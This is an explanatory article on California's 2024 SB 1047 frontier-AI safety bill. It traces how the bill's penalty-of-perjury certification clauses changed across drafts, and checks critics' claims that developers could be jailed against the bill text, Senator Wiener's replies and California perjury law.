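# Did California's SB 1047 threaten AI developers with prison for perjury?

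## What was SB 1047?

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill on the safety of the largest AI models. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote it, and three advocacy groups sponsored it: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. The Legislature passed the bill at the end of August 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later, so it never took effect. Versions of the bill before that August would have required a senior officer of each covered company to certify compliance under penalty of perjury, which led to claims that AI developers could go to prison.

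### Purpose and reach

Wiener aimed the bill at catastrophes. Deepfakes, online privacy and lost jobs were matters for other California bills that year. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), uses the term "critical harm" for what developers had to guard against, and the definition has four parts:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that causes mass casualties;
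- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, by a model or with precise instructions from one, that cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage;
- mass casualties or damage on the same scale from a model that acts with little human oversight, where the same conduct by a person would be a serious enough crime;
- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count.

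The bill would have applied to few companies. Training an AI model involves many arithmetic operations that adjust the model's internal numbers, and the number of operations is a rough gauge of how capable the model will be. A "covered model" was one whose training took more than 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a staff analysis for a hearing that June, put the computing threshold at roughly ten times the computing power used to train any model then in existence.

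The dollar figure was added later. The March version, as described in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), covered any model that was trained with more than 10^26 operations or could reasonably be expected to perform as well as such a model on common tests, regardless of cost. *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, explains that the dollar threshold was added because, as computing gets cheaper, a threshold in operations alone would eventually have caught smaller companies.

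Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on new data, complicated the question of whom the bill covered. A company that used at least 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune a covered model became the developer of a new covered model, and an August amendment added a minimum computing cost of $10 million. Otherwise, the original developer remained responsible for the altered copy. The Assembly committee's staff doubted that this could work. According to leaked figures, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. OpenAI's guidance suggested that fine-tuning begins to change a model's behavior after 50 to 100 examples, which the staff estimated at about 200,000 tokens. An outsider could therefore alter a model with a tiny fraction of the computation needed to shift legal responsibility away from the original developer.

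The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, argued that liability should fall on the user who intended harm, not on a developer who could not foresee every use. The August amendments partly addressed this objection. Calvin, policy counsel for one of the bill's sponsors, explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that a developer would be liable only if its model had materially enabled the malicious actor.

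### What developers would have had to do

Before training a model, the developer had to protect it against theft and tampering, and had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and every copy under the developer's control. It also had to write a safety and security protocol, the central document, which set out how the company would test the model and manage its risks, and the conditions under which it would shut the model down. Senior staff had to ensure that employees followed the protocol, and the company had to review it every year. Brookings notes that, beyond some high-level specifications, developers would have designed the details themselves.

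Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could reasonably cause a critical harm, record the tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release or use the model.

Other duties began once a model was in use. The developer had to report safety incidents, such as the theft of the model or a failure of its controls, to the state within 72 hours. Every year, and within 30 days of a model's first release, it also had to file a compliance statement signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior. Versions of the bill before August required the developer to make this statement under penalty of perjury and submit it to the Frontier Model Division, a state office the bill would have created. The final text also required a yearly audit by an outside firm,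 starting in 2026.

Through the spring and early summer, the protocol had to give "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The June text added that this "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". In August, Wiener replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", the ordinary standard of American negligence law, which means the care that a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation.

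The bill also required operators of large computing clusters to check the identity of customers who bought enough capacity to train a covered model. It protected employees from retaliation if they told the state about dangers, and included plans for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, for researchers and startups.

### Enforcement

California's Attorney General would ordinarily have enforced these duties through a civil suit. The penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and 30 percent for any later one. The bill covered a model built from scratch only if that computing power cost more than $100 million, so the maximum penalty for such a model would always have exceeded $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. The spring and June versions of the bill applied the same percentages to the total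 cost of developing the model, excluding labor.

The Attorney General could also have sought damages, including punitive damages, and an injunction (a court order to do or stop doing something). Auditors and cluster operators would have faced much smaller fines than developers. To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered the quality of its protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, how the protocol compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks.

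An amendment in August limited financial penalties to violations that caused death, injury, theft or harm to property, or that posed an imminent risk or threat to public safety. Brookings reports that the AI company Anthropic had asked for the change, and says it stopped the Attorney General from suing until a critical harm was imminent or had already occurred. That somewhat overstates the change, because under the final text any bodily injury or harm to property was enough, even if it fell far short of a critical harm. The limit also did not apply to injunctions, although, as Calvin points out, California courts grant those only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury.

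### Civil and criminal liability

A civil case is a claim for money or a court order. The plaintiff, here the state, generally must show that its account is more likely true than not. If the company loses, it pays or changes what it does, and nobody gets a criminal record. A company can lose even if nobody lied or intended harm, because carelessness is often enough. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis cites California's general rule that people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care, as well as for the results of their willful acts.

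In a criminal case, a prosecutor, usually a county district attorney, charges someone with a crime and must prove the charge beyond a reasonable doubt. For most serious crimes, that includes proving what the accused knew or intended. A conviction can send a person to jail or prison, which a civil penalty against a corporation cannot do.

Until August, SB 1047 carried civil penalties for breaching its safety duties and criminal liability through the certification. Each version opened with a digest by the Legislative Counsel, the Legislature's own lawyers, and CalMatters' *SB 1047*, a page from the California news organization, collects these digests. According to the digest for the 20 June text, the Attorney General would recover "a civil penalty" for violations of the bill. The digest separately describes the certification as "expanding the scope of the crime of perjury", and it mentions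 no other crime. The lawyers pointed out the change to perjury because California must normally reimburse local agencies for costs that a new state law imposes on them, but not for costs that arise from creating or changing a crime.

### From introduction to veto

BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*, a tracking page, lists ten amended versions, five from the Senate and five from the Assembly. A statement about the bill that was accurate in May could therefore be wrong by September, and it matters which text a speaker had in view. The main dates in 2024 were these:

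| Date | Event | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February | Wiener introduces the bill in the Senate | |
| 21 May | The Senate passes it | 32–1 |
| 18 June | The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection approves it with amendments | 8–0 |
| 2 July | The Assembly Judiciary Committee approves it with amendments | 9–1 |
| 15 August | The Assembly Appropriations Committee approves it with amendments | 11–3 |
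| 19 and 22 August | The Assembly amends the text, the second time on the floor | |
| 28 August | The Assembly passes it | 48–16 |
| 29 August | The Senate agrees to the Assembly's changes | 30–9 |
| 29 September | Newsom vetoes it | |

Two sets of amendments matter most to the perjury question. In its 20 June text, the Assembly removed the "limited duty exemption", which had let a developer avoid most of the duties by certifying that a model lacked hazardous capabilities. After that, every developer of a covered model had to write a protocol and assess the risks. The August amendments, which Wiener made after talks with industry, academics and open-source developers, removed the penalty of perjury and the Frontier Model Division. They also changed the standard of care and the civil penalties.

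The votes suggest that opposition grew over the summer, though the bill still passed both houses comfortably. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he objected to the bill's use of cost and computing power to decide which models to regulate. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous, and that a law covering only the largest ones could give the public a false sense of security. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and so would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model. He did not mention perjury, which had been removed from the bill about six weeks earlier.

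## What did the bill ask developers to sign under penalty of perjury?

Every version of SB 1047 before August 2024 required some developers to make a sworn statement, but the requirement changed between versions. The February version required this only of developers claiming an exemption. From mid-April, the bill also required developers without the exemption to swear each year that they had met its safety duties. By July the bill had dropped the exemption and required any company with a covered model in commercial or public use to certify its compliance under penalty of perjury shortly after release and every year after that.

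### How the perjury clauses changed

Five of the texts listed in LegiScan's *Bill Texts*, a page from a service that tracks legislation, show how the perjury clauses developed:

| Text (2024) | Claim to an exemption, before training | Certification after testing or release | Annual certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 February | Sworn | Not sworn | Not sworn |
| 8 April | Sworn | Not sworn | Not sworn |
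| 16 April | Sworn | Sworn | Sworn |
| 5 June | Sworn | Sworn | Sworn |
| 3 July | Abolished | Sworn | Sworn |

It is easy to come away from the early drafts thinking that perjury appeared only in the digest, the lawyers' summary at the front. In fact the words were in the operative text, the part that would have become law, from the first day. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), which is the bill as Wiener introduced it, let a developer make a "positive safety determination" that a planned model would lack dangerous capabilities. A developer that did so had to send the Frontier Model Division a certification "under penalty of perjury" setting out the basis for its conclusion. (Wiener renamed the determination the "limited duty exemption" in April.)

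The confusion comes from where the lawyers put the sentence about perjury in the February digest. The sentence, which said the bill would expand the crime of perjury, came right after the description of the annual certification. But the clause that created the certification did not mention perjury and required only an ordinary unsworn filing. The bill did expand perjury, but through a different filing, so a reader who checked only the certification clause could reasonably have concluded that the digest was wrong. The California Legislature's 8 April text had the same mismatch.

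The California Legislature's 16 April text removed the mismatch by adding "under penalty of perjury" to the annual certification, the certification after testing, and the digest. FastDemocracy, another tracking service, records these changes as the author's amendments, so they came from Wiener, not a committee. He may only have been repairing the mismatch, but the effect was large because the penalty of perjury now reached developers who had never asked for an exemption. The same amendments made the exemption optional by saying that a developer "may", rather than "shall", determine whether a model qualified.

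### The three sworn filings in June

Section 22603 of the California Legislature's 5 June text could require a developer to make three filings under penalty of perjury, at different points in a model's lifecycle.

Before training a model, a developer could claim the limited duty exemption if it could give reasonable assurance that the model would not have a "hazardous capability" or come close to having one, allowing for a margin of safety and later modifications. Roughly, a model had a hazardous capability if someone could use it to cause a critical harm that would be much harder to cause without it. The capability counted even if it would emerge only after outside experts fine-tuned the model to bring it out.

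The bill described one way for a planned model to qualify. The model had to score lower than some other model on the relevant benchmarks, or standard tests, and be no more capable in general. The other model had to either already have an exemption or be too small for the bill to cover and "manifestly" lack hazardous capabilities. (The clause still referred to benchmarks listed in the definition of a covered model, although the June amendments had just deleted them from that definition.) The developer then had to certify, under penalty of perjury, the basis for its determination, meaning its reasons for thinking that a model it had not yet built would be safe.

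**After training**, a developer without the exemption had to test whether the model qualified after all. It then had to file a sworn certification that it had complied with section 22603. The filing had to include the developer's basis for deciding whether the exemption applied and the methods and results of its tests. It was due within 90 days, presumably from that decision, and no more than 30 days after the model's release. In the 16 April text, only a developer that found its model exempt had to file. The June wording, "upon determining if" the exemption applied, seems to require the filing whether or not the model was exempt.

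**Every year**, a developer whose model was not exempt had to certify compliance with the whole of section 22603. This certification had to include:

- the nature and magnitude of the hazardous capabilities that the model had or might reasonably have, with the test results;
- an assessment of the risk that following the safety and security protocol would not be enough to prevent harm;
- any other useful information that the Frontier Model Division asked for.

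The annual certification bears most directly on misuse. Section 22603 required developers to put in place reasonable safeguards to prevent a person from using the model's hazardous capabilities to cause a critical harm. An officer who certified compliance would therefore have been swearing, among many other things, that the company had taken reasonable steps against misuse, not that nobody would misuse the model.

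The chief technology officer or a more senior corporate officer had to sign the annual certification. The bill required the "developer" to submit the other two certifications but did not specify who would sign them. The word "developer" may have misled people, because it ordinarily means someone who writes software. In the bill it meant the person or organization responsible for the model, which for a covered model would almost always be a company. An engineer on the staff had nothing to certify unless the company chose that engineer to sign one of the other two certifications.

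The Frontier Model Division would have reviewed the annual certifications, published summaries of its findings, and advised the Attorney General on possible violations. The other main documents developers would have had to send it, the protocol and the reports of safety incidents, would not have been signed under penalty of perjury.

### The good-faith error clause

A forecast about an untrained model can easily turn out wrong. The February text had no provision for honest mistakes, but by 8 April the bill included one. A developer that made "a good faith error" about the exemption would count as having complied if it reported the error to the Frontier Model Division within 30 days of completing training and stopped operating the model until it had met the duties for models without an exemption.

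Suppose a company certified that its next model would be less capable than one already exempt, trained it, and then found that the model gave real help in designing a pathogen. If the company told the Division within 30 days of the end of training and kept the model switched off until it had a protocol and the other protections in place, it would not have broken the exemption rules. If it found the problem four months after training ended, the clause would not protect it, even if the mistake was honest.

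A company in that position would have faced a separate test of whether its exemption was unreasonable. Under the 5 June text, an exemption was unreasonable if the developer made a wrong determination because it had failed to take account of reasonably foreseeable risks or of foreseeable weaknesses in its testing. A risk counted as foreseeable if, by the time of release, it had already been identified by another developer of a comparable model, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (a federal standards agency), the Frontier Model Division, or an organization that either agency cited. This was the closest the bill came to penalizing a failure of foresight, and the consequence was civil rather than criminal. An unreasonable exemption did not relieve the developer of the bill's ordinary duties, so the company could be in breach of them.

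The good-faith clause covered only the exemption claimed before training, so it did not protect a developer who made a mistake in the annual certification. It also concerned compliance with the bill and did not mention perjury. It probably did not need to, since perjury requires the signer to know that the statement is false, which rules out honest errors.

Both the exemption and the clause disappeared in June. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed abolishing the exemption. Its staff argued that because the bill treated models above a certain size as inherently risky, it made little sense to excuse some of them entirely. They also objected that a developer had to judge a model before it existed. The staff quoted the California Chamber of Commerce, which called this a "catch-22" because a developer needed to train a model to test it, but could not train it before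 making the determination. The Chamber overstated the problem, since a developer could skip the exemption, accept the full set of duties and start training. But it was right that a developer would have had little evidence for a sworn claim about an untrained model.

The committee's marked-up text strikes out the exemption, the sworn statement of its basis, and the good-faith clause. This was mostly an improvement for anyone worried about perjury, because the sworn statement was the filing that most resembled a prediction, and the good-faith clause had never applied to the annual certification.

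### The July text: who signed, when, and what

After the June and July committee amendments, two sworn filings remained in the bill. Subdivisions (f) and (h) of section 22603 set them out in the California Legislature's 3 July text, the last version before August.

Subdivision (f) kept the annual certification and its named signer. The duty lasted as long as the model, or any derivative of it that the developer controlled, was in commercial or public use or available for it. The certification had to contain at least:

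- the nature and magnitude of the critical harms that the model or its derivatives might reasonably cause or enable, and the outcome of the assessment made before release;
- an assessment of the risk that following the protocol would not be enough to prevent the model or its derivatives from causing or enabling critical harms;
- a description of how the signing officer had verified compliance, including the materials the officer reviewed, the testing or other evaluation that supported the certification, and contact details for any third parties the company had relied on;
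- from 2028, the most recent report by an outside auditor.

In June, the description of the officer's own checks replaced the open-ended item that had let the Frontier Model Division ask for other information. I think this was the most important change to the certification's contents, because it made the officer's diligence part of the sworn statement.

 

An officer who had checked very little would have had to say so in writing or lie. The item's wording also implied that a chief technology officer would rely on other people's work, and it required the officer to disclose that reliance.

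Subdivision (h) required a further certification of compliance within 30 days of first making a model available for commercial or public use. A developer that had already certified a model did not have to file again for derivatives of that model. The subdivision did not specify what the certification had to contain beyond compliance, or who had to sign it.

### Facts and assessments

Both July filings certified "compliance with the requirements of this section", which meant everything in section 22603. Many of those requirements are matters of plain fact, such as whether the company had a written protocol, could shut the model down, had put named senior staff in charge of compliance, had sent the Division its updated protocol within ten business days, and had reported incidents on time. Emails and internal records could show that a statement about any of these was false.

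Other requirements depended on judgment. Security had to be "appropriate in light of the risks", safeguards had to be "reasonable", and the company could not release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. Two competent engineers could disagree about all of these from the same test results. An officer who certified compliance swore to both the facts and the judgments, on a form that did not separate them.

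The required contents divide similarly. The test results, the materials the officer had read and the audit report were facts. The harms that a model "may reasonably cause or enable" and the risk that the protocol would fall short were assessments, and the text called the second an "assessment". Requiring that assessment implied that a company could follow its protocol in full and still leave some risk. An officer who honestly reported such a risk would not have made a false statement merely because the harm later happened.

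The standard for the protocol supports the same conclusion, since "reasonable assurance" expressly meant less than certainty. The 5 June text added that definition and also applied the standard to the exemption, which had previously required a developer to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability. Brookings lists the required level of confidence among the provisions that opponents misrepresented. But the definition didn't state how much less than certainty was enough, so an officer still had to decide whether the company's evidence was sufficient.

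### Why the digest mentioned the crime of perjury

The digest included the sentence about "expanding the scope of the crime of perjury" because of California's rules on reimbursing local agencies, not to announce a new crime. If the state requires a new sworn statement, some people may lie in it, and county prosecutors may then have to bring cases, which is why the same sentence called the result "a state-mandated local program".

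The last section of the February text invoked the exception for crimes, which applies when a law "creates a new crime or infraction", eliminates one, changes the penalty for one, or changes the definition of a crime. This is stock language that California bills requiring new sworn filings routinely include. Because it covers several possibilities, the quoted words alone don't show that SB 1047 created a new crime.

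"Expanding the scope" was nonetheless accurate. SB 1047 would have added a chapter to the Business and Professions Code and two sections to the Government Code. It would not have changed the Penal Code's definition of perjury, but it would have increased the number of documents in which a person could commit that crime. The sentence is therefore good evidence that the bill created some criminal exposure for the people who signed its certifications, but no evidence that a developer could commit a crime by failing to foresee misuse.

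## Who said developers could go to jail, and how did the bill's author answer?

Opponents of SB 1047 warned of jail in several different ways, and some of the warnings were much closer to the bill's text than others. They fall into three groups, according to what they said could lead to a criminal charge:

- the misuse claim: developers could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their models;
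- the misstatement claim: developers could go to jail for misrepresenting a model to the state;
- the criminal liability claim: the bill created some criminal liability for developers.

The misuse claim describes a crime of poor foresight, because a developer can fail to foresee misuse without telling the state anything false. The misstatement claim does require a false statement, but the people who made the claim did not mention that the developer had to know the statement was false. The criminal liability claim is the most modest, because it is true if the bill exposed any developer to a criminal charge for anything.

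### Who made the claims

Dean Ball, a policy analyst, made an early version of the misuse claim the week Wiener introduced the bill. He wrote in Hyperdimensional's *California's Effort to Strangle AI* that a developer who was wrong about a model's safety "would be guilty of a felony". In April he asked whether Apple's founders would have signed such a guarantee, in Marginal Revolution's *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill (from my email)* (2024). Most of the other statements came after the Senate passed the bill on 21 May. Brian Chau, executive director of the advocacy group Alliance for the Future, attacked the bill in his newsletter, From the New World, and wrote about it there again in August in *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill*.

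Anjney Midha, a general partner at the large venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), and Derrick Harris, an editor there, discussed the bill on the firm's podcast. In the episode, *California's Senate Bill 1047* (Midha and Harris, 2024), released on 6 June, they urged listeners to read the bill and spread the word. On 19 June the firm published an edited transcript with a written introduction, *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (Midha, 2024).

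Y Combinator, an accelerator that funds and advises young companies, sent lawmakers an open letter later that month. Roughly 140 AI startups also signed it, according to Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill* (2024). ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation* reports that the signers included healthcare and finance companies.

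Two industry groups gave similar warnings. Chamber of Progress, which represents technology companies, published *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* sometime after Wiener began denying the prison claim. The National Venture Capital Association (NVCA, 2024) wrote on 6 August to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee.

| Date (2024) | Speaker | Audience | Wording | Claim |
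|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 21 May | Chau, in From the New World | Newsletter readers | "incarcerate developers who fail to predict how their AI models will be used" | Misuse |
| 19 June | a16z's introduction to the Midha interview | Founders and the tech community | misrepresenting a model "could land a developer in jail for perjury" | Misstatement |
| 19 June | Harris, interviewing Midha | The same | "civil and in some cases criminal liability on model developers" | Criminal liability |
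| 19 June | Midha | The same | no rational founder would "risk jail time or financial ruin" | Close to misuse |
| By 24 June | Y Combinator and startups, quoted in Silicon Republic | California lawmakers | "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software" | Misuse |
| Undated | Chamber of Progress | The public | failing to imagine every harm "could result in being charged with perjury" | Misuse |
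| 6 August | NVCA | Assembly Appropriations chair | "Potential imprisonment for misrepresenting a model’s capabilities" | Misstatement |
| August, after the amendments | Chau, in From the New World | Newsletter readers | "arresting researchers for publishing open source models" | Goes beyond misuse |

### Jail for failing to foresee misuse

Chau described the bill as a trap in which a developer could either apply for the limited duty exemption and risk a felony perjury charge, or go without it and face months or years of compliance work. The penalty of perjury reached further than he said, because by then developers without the exemption also had to file sworn certifications, but neither route made it a crime to predict wrongly.

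Chau's best evidence was a cost estimate from the Senate Appropriations Committee. He quoted the committee as expecting counties to spend "hundreds of thousands of dollars" on extra incarceration because the bill expanded felony perjury. This is good evidence for the criminal liability claim, since the committee would not estimate incarceration costs for a bill with no criminal consequences. It does not support the misuse claim, because the committee attributed the cost to perjury, not to a new offense of failing to predict what users would do.

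Y Combinator's letter was perhaps the most influential version of the claim, and Wiener and Brookings both rebutted it. The letter's main argument was about civil responsibility. Y Combinator and the startups wrote that responsibility for misuse should rest "with those who abuse these tools", and that developers often cannot predict every application of a model. They then added the sentence about jail and called the result "a standard of product liability no other product in the world suffers from".

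That last phrase confuses product liability with perjury. Product liability makes a company pay for harm its product causes, usually regardless of whether the company was honest. Perjury punishes a person for a false sworn statement. Under SB 1047, an officer who swore that the company had tested a model when it had not could have committed perjury even if nobody misused the model. An officer who honestly described the company's tests and safeguards would not have committed perjury merely because someone later got around them.

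Y Combinator's letter said developers could go to jail "simply" for failing to anticipate misuse. The word "simply" implied that they could be jailed without having lied, which no version of the bill supported. The letter could reasonably have warned that, in practice, a prosecutor might question after a disaster whether the officer who signed the certification had really believed it.

Most of the startups that signed would also probably never have filed a certification, because their models would have been far too cheap for the bill to cover. Their other complaints, including those about the shutdown requirement and the bill's effect on open-source AI, could still have mattered to companies that built products on other developers' models.

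Chamber of Progress wrote that anyone developing a covered model "must" affirm that the model had no hazardous capability. It argued that this covered harms caused by any user of any app built on the model, so a developer had to imagine every bad outcome or risk a perjury charge. The first claim was wrong because the affirmation it quoted belonged to the limited duty exemption, which had been optional since April and was removed from the bill on 20 June. The group also left out the standard of reasonableness that a developer claiming the exemption had to meet.

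The same page included a comparison Ball had made in *The Orange County Register*. He imagined an attacker with poor English who asks a chatbot for a professional-sounding email, then uses the email to steal passwords from a wastewater plant. He wrote that the developer might face a perjury investigation, which he compared to "prosecuting Ford because a Mustang was used in a bank heist".

Ball's comparison leaves out the sworn statement. Ford has told the state nothing about the Mustang in his example, so it cannot have lied to the state about it. A closer parallel would be a Ford executive who swears that the company has tested the car's brakes, knowing it has not. The email is also a doubtful example of a hazardous capability, because the bill's definition covered only catastrophic harms that would be significantly more difficult to cause without a covered model. The attacker in the story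 wrote all the malicious code himself and needed help only with his English, and he could have found that help in many other places.

Chamber of Progress then answered Wiener's denials that the bill threatened prison. It quoted the words "a certification under penalty of perjury" and noted that California punishes perjury with up to four years in prison. The quotation was accurate for every version of the bill before August. But it shows only that someone could go to prison for lying in a certification, while the group had just told its readers that a failure of imagination might be enough for a prison sentence.

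Brookings quotes one critic who went further, saying the bill gave the Frontier Model Division "police powers" to jail developers for the "thoughtcrime" of doing AI research. The Division could not have arrested or prosecuted anyone. In August, after Wiener removed the penalty of perjury, Chau welcomed the change as an end to "arresting researchers for publishing open source models". No version of the bill made publishing a model a crime, although a company that released one with an unreasonable risk of critical harm could have faced a civil suit.

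### Jail for misrepresenting a model

The written introduction to a16z's interview was much closer to the bill's text. It linked jail to perjury, and perjury to misrepresenting a model's capabilities to the new state agency. Developers would have had to describe hazardous capabilities in sworn filings, so a developer who lied about them could have faced a perjury charge. But a16z left out the requirement that the developer know the statement was false. "Misrepresenting" often suggests dishonesty, but people also use it for honest errors, and a worried founder could easily have read it that way.

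Harris was less careful in the interview itself. He correctly said the bill would impose "civil and in some cases criminal liability", but then wrongly said developers of covered models would have to prove that nobody could use their models for the attacks listed in the bill. The bill required only "reasonable assurance".

Midha addressed both points, objecting to "civil and criminal liability" for developers "when downstream users do something bad" and later saying that no rational founder or academic would risk jail to advance the technology. He never quite said that a developer could go to prison for someone else's misuse, but a listener who heard both remarks would probably have believed it. The firm's own introduction had described more accurately what could lead to jail.

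Bobby Franklin, the president of NVCA, also wrote of imprisonment for misrepresenting a model's capabilities. His letter wrongly listed imprisonment among the penalties for a developer's "failure to make these certifications". A company that failed to file a certification would have broken the bill's civil rules, but its officers would have committed perjury only if they signed a certification they knew to be false.

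Much of the letter also described earlier versions of the bill. When Franklin wrote, the 3 July text had been the current version for more than a month. He quoted the requirement that a developer "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability, but Wiener had replaced that wording on 5 June, and the Assembly had removed the whole exemption two weeks later. Franklin's description of the fines, as a share of development costs excluding labor, matched the spring and June versions. He also used the bill's original title, which ended in "Systems Act" instead of "Models Act".

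These errors affected some of Franklin's arguments, but his warning about imprisonment for misrepresentation was still broadly right. The letter implied that developers still had to swear to a forecast about an untrained model, a requirement that had been removed. But the bill still required an annual certification, and an officer who knowingly misdescribed a model's possible harms in it could have faced a perjury charge.

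Investors disagreed about what could send developers to jail. Y Combinator told lawmakers that a failure of foresight could, while NVCA told them that misrepresentation could. A16z published accurate and misleading versions of the claim on the same page.

Other critics objected to the certification without claiming that misuse was itself a crime. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, warned of jail for perjury in *California’s Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, but acknowledged that relying on expert advice could help a developer show it had not meant to lie. Daniel Jeffries, who ran the startup Kentaurus AI, told Goldman (2024), in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, that he had read every version and that "the essence of the bill remains the same". He objected to signing under penalty of perjury when the standards were vague and the rules could "change overnight".

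### Wiener's letter of 1 July

Wiener had already responded to the warnings in the spring. According to Ball in Hyperdimensional's *California Senate Passes SB 1047*, he said that prosecutors would use the perjury charge only in extreme cases of "lying to the government". His fullest answer was an open letter to the leaders of Y Combinator and a16z, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), published on the bill's website.

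Wiener answered the jail claim first. He quoted Y Combinator's sentence, called it "categorically false — and, frankly, irresponsible", and described it as a scare tactic that would make founders think they could go to jail if something went wrong with a model. He also said the bill did not apply to startups, meaning that few of them would spend $100 million on training a model.

Senator Scott Wiener answered that perjury requires a person to knowingly make a false statement under oath, which he called "an intentional lie". People who lie on a driver's license application or a tax return already face the same penalty, he wrote. He added that perjury does not cover good-faith mistakes, harms that result from a model, or incorrect predictions about how a model will perform.

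Each of these exclusions answered a version of the claim then in circulation. If harm from a model is not perjury, Y Combinator was wrong that misuse alone could send a developer to jail. If a wrong prediction is not perjury, Ball and Chau were wrong that a developer who misjudged a model's safety would be guilty of a felony. The exclusion of good-faith mistakes answered the claim, reported in mid-August by Lovely (2024) in *California’s AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*, that the bill would allow the state to jail founders "for innocent paperwork mistakes". Wiener cited no statute or court decision, but Brookings compared his account with California's legal test for perjury and found that it held up.

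His next sentence was less careful. He wrote that suggesting otherwise only frightened developers about "criminal exposure that simply does not exist in the bill". But in the following paragraph he acknowledged that the bill did carry criminal liability, "limited to people who intentionally lie to the government". Read literally, the two statements contradict each other, because anyone who can be prosecuted for lying has criminal exposure.

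Wiener's statements are easier to reconcile in context. "Otherwise" refers to the mistakes, harms and wrong predictions he had just listed. He was denying that the bill made any of those a crime, not that an officer could commit perjury by lying. Quoting only the phrase about criminal exposure makes it look as if he rejected the criminal liability claim, when he had accepted a narrow form of it.

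Wiener's criticism of a16z was weaker. He called Harris's line about "civil and in some cases criminal liability" misleading rather than false. He said it suggested that the bill covered startups, but Harris's next sentence was about developers who "build a model that’s covered by this bill". He also said the line failed to mention that only liars faced criminal liability. That was a fair criticism of the line, but he did not mention that a16z's introduction had tied jail to misrepresentation. *Lies and deception*, an article by Lovely and a colleague, repeated the criticism of a16z and made the same omission. Midha's remark about founders and academics risking jail would have been a better target, since hardly any of them could have afforded to train a covered model.

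The letter also misstated when the Attorney General could sue. Wiener wrote that this could happen only if a developer neglected its safety duties "and if a catastrophe then occurs", but the bill had no such condition at the time. The August amendments later added a looser limit, and Lovely reported that month that Wiener was still reluctant to give up all enforcement before harm occurred. The error made the bill's penalties sound milder than they were, but it does not affect what he wrote about perjury.

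A16z's lawyers replied on 2 August that the bill's criminal penalties would deter innovation. Three days later, in an interview with the legal publication Lawfare, Wiener said that some people at a16z kept telling developers that the bill "will send them to prison", and called this "absolutely false" (Frazier, Wiener and Patja 2024, *State Senator Scott Wiener on His Controversial AI Bill, SB 1047*). He was right that the bill would not send developers to prison for building models or for what other people did with them. But this time he left out the exception for intentional lies. Under the text then before the Assembly, an officer who knowingly signed a false certification could have gone to prison.

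## What counts as perjury in California, and would a wrong prediction qualify?

A wrong prediction is not perjury in California if the person who signed it believed it. Perjury means knowingly stating something false about a material matter, under oath or under penalty of perjury. Wiener's summary of the crime was close to right, but he did not mention section 125 of the Penal Code, under which people can commit perjury by vouching for something when they are aware that they don't know whether it is true. That section would have posed the greatest risk to an officer who signed an SB 1047 certification without checking it.

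### The elements of the crime

Section 118 of the California Penal Code (*Perjury And Subornation Of Perjury*, 2007) applies to people who lie under oath and to people who lie in a statement that the law lets them make under penalty of perjury. SB 1047's certifications were of the second kind, so an officer could have committed perjury without swearing an oath before a judge or notary. The section covers statements made anywhere, so signing outside California would have made no difference.

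California judges read juries a standard instruction on perjury, the Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 2640. Perjury (Pen. Code, § 118)* (2025). For a written certification, the prosecutor has to prove six things:

1. The defendant certified something under penalty of perjury, in circumstances where the law permitted it.
2. The defendant willfully stated that the information was true while knowing it was false.
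3. The information was material.
4. The defendant knew that the statement was under penalty of perjury.
5. The defendant intended to certify falsely.
6. The defendant signed the certificate and delivered it to someone else, intending it to circulate as true.

Because of the delivery requirement, an officer who signed a false certification but never delivered it would not have committed perjury, though a prosecutor might try to charge an attempt.

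The statement must also be false, and the jurors must all agree on at least one particular false statement. This would have mattered under SB 1047 because an officer would have certified compliance with dozens of duties at once. A prosecutor could not have won a conviction by persuading some jurors that the company lied about its tests and others that it lied about its security.

Under Section 118 of the California Penal Code, a jury cannot convict someone of perjury if the only proof that the statement was false is one person's testimony contradicting the defendant. A former employee's testimony that the company never ran its tests would therefore not be enough, but that testimony together with missing entries in the company's test logs might be.

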